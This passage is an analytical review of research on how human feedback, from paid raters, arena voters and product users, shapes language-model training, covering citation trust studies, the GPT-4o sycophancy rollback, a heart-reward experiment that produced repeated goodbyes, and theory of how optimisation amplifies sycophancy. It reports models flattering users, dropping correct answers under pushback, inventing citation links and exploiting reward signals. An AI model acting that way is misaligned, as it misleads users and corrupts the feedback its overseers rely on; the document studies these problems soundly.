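Experiments can separate the effect of citations from that of the text around them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got "valid" citations, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions.

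Even the valid citations were added after ChatGPT had written the answers, so they weren't its sources. Separate software searched Google for pages relevant to each answer and attached the top results. The lookup belief would encourage participants to think, mistakenly, that the chatbot had found its answers on those pages, but the researchers didn't ask them where they thought the answers came from.

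Ding and colleagues found that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, with no significant difference between one and five. In Search Arena, however, answers with more citations won more often. These results are compatible, because someone rating a single answer may care only whether it has a source, while someone comparing two answers can see which has more. Search Arena's answers were also much longer, so they contained more claims that needed a source.

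According to the paper's abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but its results show that participants trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones. Both can be true if trust in answers with random citations falls between trust in answers with valid citations and trust in answers with none. In the statistical model, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and having random ones lowered it by 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.1 over no citations, small enough to be chance. The study therefore shows that people trust an answer more when it has citations, but it doesn't show that random citations raise trust as much as valid ones, or that they raise it at all.

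Participants checked so few citations that it isn't clear how they could have noticed the citations were random. They hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%). If those checks alone had lowered trust, each would have had to lower it by nearly three points. But when participants checked random citations, their trust in the answer still averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Each person saw only one kind of citation, so differences between the people in each group may explain much of the rest. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all of the study's results look more certain than they are.

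The 9.77% figure probably overstates how often people verified anything, since hovering showed only the page's address. But 42% of the participants who had citations checked at least one, so checking wasn't limited to a few unusually careful people. Those with five citations were more likely to check than those with one. Participants also gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. The abstract describes this as trust decreasing when people checked, but people may check the answers they already doubt.

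### The same text with and without references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read nine answers taken from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The questions covered subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. References raised trust by 0.091 on a seven-point scale, a reliable but very small effect. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

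For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also tested versions in which they replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link. This made no significant difference to trust. One bad link among several good ones is easy to miss, so the result is less surprising than if every reference had been bad. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more, but the researchers found no sign that participants noticed the bad links.

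Two of Google's original answers contained errors. The answer about how governments fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". This was one of the three questions for which references significantly increased trust, even though the article's title should have alerted readers to the error.

Li and Aral also compared different beliefs about the same text, which bears directly on the lookup belief. They showed one group the answers laid out as ordinary Google results and told them that AI hadn't created the information. This group trusted the answers only 0.043 points more than people who saw the same words as AI output, and the difference was no longer significant in one of the additional checks. The group was somewhat more willing to share the answers with a friend (by 0.141 points). Another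 group read an explanation, adapted from Google's, that the AI system backs up its output with web results. On average, this made no difference to trust.

People trusted the text almost equally whether they thought a search engine had found it or AI had written it. This is evidence that believing an answer was looked up does not have a large effect on trust, at least for answers without hedges or links. Neither comparison had participants choose between two answers or measured what they already believed.

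Citations may matter even less when people already have an opinion. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), 66 people who described themselves as liberal or conservative read six chatbot answers about divisive political issues. Half of the answers had citations, which had no significant effect on trust. But on seven-point scales, participants rated the chatbot's competence 0.55 points higher and its morality 0.97 points higher when its answer fitted their politics than when it challenged them. Moderate answers did about as well as answers that fitted. A study this small could easily miss an effect the size of the one Li and Aral found, so the two results don't conflict. Still, the findings suggest that agreement influences people much more than citations do on political questions.

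### How good the citations are

People's failure to check citations matters more when many citations don't support their claims. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four search products with 1,450 questions each for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Human annotators found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The products have changed too much since then for these percentages to describe current ones.

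In the study, Microsoft's Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest ratings for usefulness, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest ratings. The correlation between usefulness and citation accuracy was −0.96, but it was based on the averages of just four products, whose usefulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5.

The annotators rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so the result also doesn't mean that people liked bad citations. Liu and colleagues think it comes from how the products wrote their answers. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased web pages. A copied sentence nearly always has full support, but it may not answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat cited pages about biological evolution, while YouChat gave a relevant answer with no citations. Feedback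 about usefulness alone could therefore reward poorly supported answers even if the people giving it never saw a link. Liu and colleagues expect that products can avoid this trade-off and be both useful and well sourced.

More recent measurements address a simpler problem, whether the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. In total, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open, including those of real pages that have since disappeared. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented addresses at the highest rates. Models that gave more citations didn't make fewer errors per citation, so a long list of sources isn't evidence that a model was careful.

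Answers in Search Arena have about six citations on average. If each citation's address had the same independent chance of being invented, 17% of six-citation answers would contain at least one invented address at the lowest of these rates, and 57% would at the highest. Real errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the share of affected answers smaller.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave models a tool for testing web addresses and had them correct their own citations, the share of links that didn't open fell below 1%, although some models used the tool better than others. But a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and a person or another model has to read the page to detect that.

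### When it makes sense to prefer a cited answer

People can prefer answers with citations without holding a false belief about chatbots, because a citation lets them check a claim and decide whether they trust the source. One link to the tax authority's website can confirm a tax deadline in seconds. Checking everything in an analysis based on ten long reports could take longer than doing the research, but readers can still check the claim that matters most to them.

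Trusting a cited answer more without opening its links can even be sensible, because links suggest that a search took place and searching often makes answers more accurate. But this works only if citations accompany real research. If training rewards every extra link regardless of what the page contains, a model can get a higher reward by adding links, and they become weaker evidence of research. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the links were no evidence of research, because the software added them after the answer was finished.

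Researchers could adapt that design to measure how much the lookup belief contributes. They could show everyone the same answer with the same links, but tell one group that the model read the pages before writing and another that software attached the links afterwards. People who value links only for checking should like the answer equally either way. If people like it less when told that the links came later, they were treating the links as evidence of where the answer came from.

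The effect of irrelevant citations on feedback training also depends on how many people check citations before they vote. According to the Search Arena coefficient, an answer with one unit more of irrelevant citations beats an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the time. Suppose 10% of voters began checking citations, roughly the rate in Ding and colleagues' experiment, and all of them rejected the answer with more irrelevant citations. If the other 90% voted as before, that answer would still win 0.9 × 0.57, or 51%, of comparisons, and a reward model would still learn to favour it slightly. If a quarter of voters checked, it would win only 43%, and the reward model would learn to penalise irrelevant citations.

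## Whose judgements reach the training process

Visitors to Search Arena wrote their own questions, followed no instructions and voted at their own pace. Many of the people whose judgements companies train on work under very different conditions. A belief about chatbots can influence training only through people who give feedback. The share of raters, and of users who click on a thumbs up, who would choose "database" in the Searchlight survey therefore matters more than the share of the public who chose it (45%).

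There appears to be no published survey of how raters think language models produce their answers, although companies may have asked them privately. Most public evidence is about how raters work and what companies tell them. It can at least show how much a mistaken belief could affect their choices.

### Raters, experts, voters and users

| | What they know about the system | Time | Checking facts | Who wrote the question |
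|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Rules for judging answers, but not always where the answers came from | Often a limit for each task | A quick search, if the rules and the deadline allow it | Usually someone else |
| Domain experts | Similar rules, sometimes more specialised | Depends on the contract | Can spot some errors from memory | Sometimes the expert |
| Arena voters | That two unnamed models wrote the answers | No limit | Can search or open links, but nobody requires it | The voter |
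| Product users | Whatever the product shows them, such as a notice that it is searching | No limit | Can search or open links, but nobody requires it | The user |

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early OpenAI project, paid labellers ranked the answers to 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set. Customers had written 80% of those prompts and labellers the rest. A rater in that position has to guess what a stranger wanted. The stranger knows, but probably asked because they didn't know the answer, so they are less likely to notice an error. (They may also be readier than a rater to reward an answer that agrees with them.)

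Domain experts can judge an answer by its content, so they have less reason to rely on its wording. A cardiologist who knows the right dose of a drug doesn't need to interpret "I'm not sure". But the same cardiologist may not know how language models work, and might think that a chatbot had copied a wrong dose from an old website. Outside cardiology, they would be in much the same position as any other rater.

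Companies don't always match raters to subjects. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes guidance from late 2024 in which Google reportedly told a contractor, GlobalLogic, that its reviewers should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. Companies may also select raters for other skills, such as writing. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers at Anthropic chose good writers because they expected them to better judge which answers were helpful and harmless. Good writers may well be better at judging clarity, but they may not be able to check facts such as dates.

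### Instructions and deadlines

The most detailed account of raters' work is *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), for which six contract workers on Bard spoke to a reporter. Alba reported that some earned as little as $14 an hour and had deadlines as short as three minutes. They judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. In its guidelines, Google asked them to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example answer gave the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film, which Google treated as a minor error.

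The workers also said they didn't know where the answers came from or where their feedback went. If so, they had to infer how the system worked from the text alone, as a member of the public would. With three minutes to judge an answer on an unfamiliar subject, they probably relied heavily on how it sounded.

Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, that the ratings didn't directly affect its models' output, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. Conditions may also have changed since 2023. The report shows that raters can work with little more information than the public has, but not how common this is now.

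Instructions can also lead raters to the same preferences as the lookup belief might. Google often asked these raters whether an answer contained verifiable evidence, so a rater who favoured an answer with sources may have been following instructions. By contrast, OpenAI told labellers on the 2022 project to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, at least for the final evaluations. It had also selected those labellers partly for how closely their rankings matched its researchers' own.

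Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that companies rarely make clear what raters' judgements are for. Raters may be extending the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may be giving evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave.

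Raters might mark down an accurate hedge because they think it signals a failed search. If their job is to extend the developers' judgement, developers who know better can overrule them. If their job is to give evidence about whether the answer is correct, they have made a mistake, and the company should look for better-informed raters. But if they represent the public, the company has some reason to respect their preference even though it disagrees. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and deciding the raters' role in each. A company could then ask experts whether an answer is correct and ask a representative sample of the public whether they like its tone.

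### The GPT-4o episode

Product users rate responses without instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI gave their feedback more influence over GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and soon had to withdraw the updated version.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

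In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said that it regularly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in training to help teach its models to apply the Model Spec, its written description of how they should behave.

A few days later, OpenAI gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI had found such data useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

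The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the main cause of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had run an A/B test, which gives different groups of people different versions of a product, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. User judgements had therefore served as a reward in training and then as evidence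 that the training had gone well. Because the test relied on the same kind of judgement as the training, it was unlikely to expose a weakness in that judgement.

This is strong evidence for the third link of the hypothesis, that ordinary users' judgements can reach training. It isn't evidence for the second link, because neither account describes what users thought ChatGPT was doing when it answered them.

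### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta report a more controlled test of the same idea in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They argue that expert raters who follow a company's guidelines may not want what everyday users want, so they trained a model on hearts, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can give to a message by pressing and holding it. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

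Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers built a set of a million examples in which they raised that share to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), changing only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

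| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the most heavily trained version of the language model sometimes wrote one goodbye after another to users who had typed gibberish. The people who gave the hearts presumably didn't want more goodbyes, but hearts, like preference data, don't show why someone liked a message.

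The 28% increase amounts to about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Hearts were also most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A small and unusual part of the chatbot's use therefore influenced how it replied to everyone in the test.

The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which is the most worrying result for questions of fact. A manual review found that users did give hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. But if they couldn't tell which answers were correct, the reward model couldn't learn the difference from their hearts. Answer length hardly changed, falling by 2% in the most heavily trained version. This is little evidence about whether users like short answers, because the researchers had made the reward model's scores depend little on length.

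### What else users approve of

Anthropic has studied its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although the study doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude on them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave a user with false beliefs about reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

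The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgement against their own values. These users had often expressed regret.

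The difference suggests that users punish harm once they recognise it. Someone a chatbot has misled usually doesn't know it, and may give a thumbs up because the false answer convinced them. A user who mistakes a plain statement for a retrieved fact could likewise give a thumbs up to an answer with a wrong date.

These results are observational, so other explanations are possible. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different answer.

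Votes on public sites can reach training too. In their slides on Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues name Olmo 3, an open language model, as an example of a model trained using their data. They don't specify whether the training used the votes or only the conversations, so the voters' preference for citations may not have affected Olmo 3.

### Errors that many raters share

Companies often check raters by comparing their choices with "gold-standard" answers from the developers, or by measuring how often raters agree with one another. Measuring agreement works well for catching carelessness, because two people who choose at random between two answers will agree only half the time, but it works poorly for catching a mistake that most raters make.

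A company that treats agreement between raters as a sign of quality can mistake a shared belief for better rating. Suppose two raters independently choose between two equally accurate answers, one plain and one hedged. If neither rater has a preference, they agree 50% of the time. If a shared belief makes each of them choose the plain answer 80% of the time, they both choose it in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose the hedged one in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree 68% of the time. If most raters held the belief and the company dismissed those who disagreed most with their colleagues, it would tend to lose the people who didn't hold the belief.

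Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analyse a similar problem, which is how raters' state of mind as they work might affect their judgements. For example, a rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They present this as a hypothesis to test and don't claim to have found the effect in any model.

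Their arithmetic also applies to a shared belief. Let f be the fraction of judgements that come from raters affected by the belief, and δ the amount by which it raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer. The overall chance then rises by f × δ. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, the rise is 0.03, for example from 50% to 53%. As a company collects more judgements, random mistakes average out, but this shift remains and the company only becomes surer of the 53%. A reward model fitted to those choices would give that kind of answer an extra reward of about 0.12.

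Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a set of rules may also make mistakes together. This doesn't change the average shift, but it does mean that a large workforce provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of raters, n is the number in each group, and ρ is how strongly judgements within a group correlate. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the company has the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured ρ for preference raters. But large groups under shared management exist. The Nation (2025) includes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers, employed by seven to ten contractors.

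Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest auditing preference data for this problem by looking for changes over time. Raters' choices might drift during a long session or after a run of distressing prompts, or many raters might shift at once when a company changes its rules. This audit would probably not detect the lookup belief, because a belief that raters bring to the job and keep doesn't cause drift.

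Gold-standard answers have a better chance of identifying raters who think of language models as databases. Developers could include pairs in which the hedged answer is clearly better, such as two answers to a question that historians haven't settled, and see which raters reject it. This works only if the developers don't share the raters' mistake, but people who build language models are unlikely to.

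### Teaching people to give feedback

Companies could also train raters in how to express what they want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. The vehicle gains points for collecting coins and reaching its goal, and loses a point for every move. Participants learned the scoring and then chose between pairs of short routes.

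A learning algorithm can interpret such a choice in at least two ways. It can assume that people choose the route that scored more points, or that they choose the route with better decisions. The two can conflict. For example, buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. If the algorithm assumes one rule and people follow the other, it may learn the wrong values.

In one experiment, the researchers taught ten people to choose by points and ten to choose by the quality of the decisions, and gave another ten no such training. Both kinds of training moved people's choices significantly towards the rule they had learned. In a follow-up, other participants did the training and then played a different game. The points rule carried over, but the decision rule didn't, perhaps because working it out had tired the participants.

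Rewording the question had a smaller effect. When the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path people preferred, choices shifted slightly towards points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. These groups had only nine people each.

Choices that fitted the algorithm's assumption usually helped it learn the game's real scoring. But after people trained on the points rule in the first game, the algorithm learned less well from their choices, even though they followed the rule closely.

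The researchers were trying to change how people's choices expressed their values, not the values themselves. A chatbot company could similarly explain to raters that choosing a plain answer over a hedged one teaches the model to hedge less, whatever their reason for choosing it. The grid experiments can't show whether raters would then choose differently. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their judgements when they thought they were training a system, and sometimes overrode their own opinion to teach it a norm. Raters' feedback may therefore depend on what they believe about training as well as what they believe about the answers.

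### Principles, AI judges and automatic checks

Human ratings are now one of several training signals. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often generate training data from a specification or constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave, although human feedback remains central. In its second account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI listed several factors in its rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. It didn't give their relative weights, so outsiders can't work out how much a rater's mistaken belief could affect training.

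Written principles could counteract the lookup belief because the people who write them know how language models work. A principle that a model should admit doubt when it has reason to can favour a hedged answer that raters would reject. But other rewards can outweigh a principle. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

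Language models that judge answers in place of people have no three-minute deadline, and with the right tools they could open every link, which very few participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment tried to do. But training on human preference data, or on the vast amount of text in which references accompany careful work, could have led them to favour answers with references.

It isn't clear how far AI judges share people's preference for citations or an authoritative tone. Developers could measure the effect of citations by showing a judge the same answer with supporting references, with irrelevant ones and with none. If the judge scored the answer as highly with irrelevant references as with supporting ones, it would share the weakness that Search Arena's votes suggest people have.

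Two studies provide some evidence on whether reward models pick up other human tastes. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models penalised hedges. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts, designed to invite disempowering replies, to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers strengthens the optimisation pressure, but it did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model didn't show the strong preference for such answers that users' thumbs ratings had suggested, but it did little to discourage them either.

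People's beliefs about chatbots have the least influence on automatic checks, such as running a program's tests. But these checks can't easily determine whether a summary of several sources is fair or a recommendation suits the person who asked for it. Most prompts on Search Arena called for more than a simple fact, and developers still need a person, or a model that learned from people, to judge many of the answers to those prompts.

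## How training turns a preference for agreement into sycophancy

In 2023, the models behind the leading chatbots would often abandon a correct answer if a user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions in one such test. The other four models they tested, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, were also sycophantic to some degree. Companies have since replaced these models, but later researchers still use the study's tests and its account of where the sycophancy came from.

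### What people and reward models chose

Human feedback had played a part in training all five models, so Sharma and colleagues looked at what such feedback rewarded. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a formula to predict people's choices from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, which made it roughly as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

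Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether people chose it, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The data therefore rewarded both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

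To study that conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers to users who stated them. Claude 2's reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so a polished argument was being compared with a short statement that gave no reasons.

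Crowdworkers compared the same sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, without being able to look anything up. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else, so their mistakes can't be explained by wanting their own stated opinions confirmed. Many probably couldn't tell which answer was right.

Training on these preferences made models more sycophantic in some ways but not others, so a theory of how training amplifies sycophancy also has to explain why it sometimes does the opposite. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased when users said they liked or disliked the work, and it more often repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers with another model and kept the one that Claude 2's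 reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell.

### How optimisation reweights answers

Shapira and colleagues supply such a theory. They treat a model as a list of possible answers to a prompt, each with some probability, and ask how training changes those probabilities. In an idealised version of training, including the usual penalty for drifting far from the starting model, the best result is:

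new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × r) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. β is the optimisation pressure, although in Lang and colleagues' formula it stood for how reliably people choose the better option. The result is called a tilted policy because it shifts the original probabilities towards answers with higher rewards. Real training algorithms only approximate it.

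In the invented example of plain and hedged answers, the reward model ended up scoring the plain answer 0.48 higher. If we set the hedged answer's reward to 0, the formula gives it a weight of 1 for any β and gives the plain answer a weight of exp(0.48 × β). The table shows how often the model would give the plain answer after training, for three starting points.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
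|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 72% | 22% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 92% | 55% | 10% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, then at β = 1 it ends up giving the plain answer 62% of the time, which matches the share of comparisons that answer won. At β = 5 it gives the plain answer 92% of the time, although people chose the hedged one in 38% of comparisons. People's preferences are the same in both rows, but training acts more strongly on the reward gap when β is 5.

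Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers any behaviour, including agreement with a user's false belief. It gives the change in how often a model shows the behaviour as:

change = covariance(behaviour, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is measured over the original model's answers, and it is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to have larger weights. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes:

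change = p × (1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / Z

Here p is how often the original model shows the behaviour, m1 is the average weight of answers that show it, and m0 is the average weight of the rest. In the example where the model starts at 50% and β is 1, the increase is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.62 − 1) / 1.31, or about 0.12, which brings the rate to 62%.

The term p × (1 − p) is largest when the model is evenly divided and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model which gives confident answers, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy for training to amplify. That is right for weak pressure, but the table's last column shows that it can fail under strong pressure. A behavior that starts at 1% barely changes at β = 1 but grows tenfold at β = 5.

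### When agreement gets the higher reward

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. Some of the model's possible answers agree, and others correct the user. When optimisation pressure is weak, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, so whether training makes the model agree more depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap.

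When training pressure is strong, rare answers with very high rewards can affect the result more than average rewards do. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth, a superb one, has a reward of 3. Corrections then have an average reward of 0.3. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, weak pressure (β = 0.5) raises agreement to 55%, but stronger pressure (β = 2) cuts it to 15% because it makes the superb corrections far more common. Similarly, a few unusually persuasive agreeing answers can increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average reward.

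The mean reward gap comes from people's choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, a combination Shapira and colleagues call a mixed pair. For each mixed pair, they convert the probability P that people choose the agreeing answer to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs is the mixed-pair bias statistic, which equals the mean reward gap if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and there is enough data.

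Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can get a lower average reward than correction even when people usually prefer it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something so plainly wrong that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of its comparisons with corrections. Measured in log-odds, its reward advantage is 0.41 for the ordinary answers but −4.60 for the terrible ones, which is enough to bring the average down to about −0.09.

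In this example, training would reduce sycophancy only if the pressure were very weak. By β = 1, training would have turned an even split into 57% agreement, because it can remove the few terrible answers and keep the ones people like. So the reward gap can be negative even when a majority favors agreement, and strong training can still increase agreement despite that negative gap.

People's choices can also favor agreement without the learned rewards favoring it, if no set of scores fits those choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which people usually prefer B to D, D to C, and C to B. The bias statistic is positive (0.32), but agreeing answers score slightly lower on average than corrections under the best-fitting rewards (a difference of −0.07). Shapira and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if the bias is large enough compared with the reward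 model's errors.

### Measurements on public reward models

The theory doesn't predict how often reward models favour agreement, so Shapira and colleagues measured it using factual questions from the tests that Sharma and colleagues had built. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Public reward models then scored all 128.

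The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and on slightly more when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Correcting answers therefore had the higher average reward on most prompts. This could explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the same reward model can encourage agreement on one question and discourage it on another.

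The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly or with fewer hedges, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. This is a serious possibility because Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise hedges. The three reward models were also small and public, so they may not resemble the ones that large companies use.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the reward gap predicts what happens under optimisation. They varied the strength of optimisation with best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. When N is 16, an answer that scores higher than 90% of the model's answers becomes about 3.3 times as common, while a middle-scoring answer almost disappears.

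The researchers divided the prompts according to whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first set of prompts and fell on the second, as the theory predicts. They had measured this gap in reward on a different model's answers, so the result shows that the gap carries over between models. But they used the same reward model to measure the gap and to pick the answers, which makes the match with the theory less surprising. The result also doesn't show why people's choices produced the gap.

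In one comparison, a version of a public model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the public model itself. This is consistent with reinforcement learning amplifying sycophancy, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reward gap as the cause.

### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

Some sycophancy is present before feedback training starts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from models that had only been pretrained to finished products. They used multiple-choice questions so they could read the probability the model gave to each option.

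Every pretrained model already shifted towards an answer when the prompt contained a claim that the answer was right. The models shifted more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who admitted to usually being wrong. This is unsurprising in models trained on human writing, where professors are right more often than such strangers.

When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every version trained further dropped correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. Some of these versions had been trained only on example answers, not on people's choices between answers, so those choices can't be the only reason models give way to objections. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held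 ones.

Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage causes sycophancy, and Yao and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to how researchers measure sycophancy. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence is greater than the answer's initial lead. Suppose a user's claim reduces the lead by 1.5 in both a pretrained and a finished model. If the lead was 1 in the pretrained model and 2 in the finished one, only the pretrained model changes its answer, although the claim influenced both equally. Later training tends to increase these leads, so counting changed answers can make a finished model look more independent than it is.

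### People who judge answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might favour agreement. A rater may like an answer that treats the user kindly, even if the rater doesn't share the user's false belief. Or the rater may share that belief and choose the answer that seems correct. The second reason should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because the belief in the prompt is then their own.

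They therefore conjecture that feedback from people who judge answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. If they are right, votes on public testing sites and thumbs up from product users carry a higher risk of sycophancy than the judgements of paid raters. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture, but OpenAI changed several things in that update.

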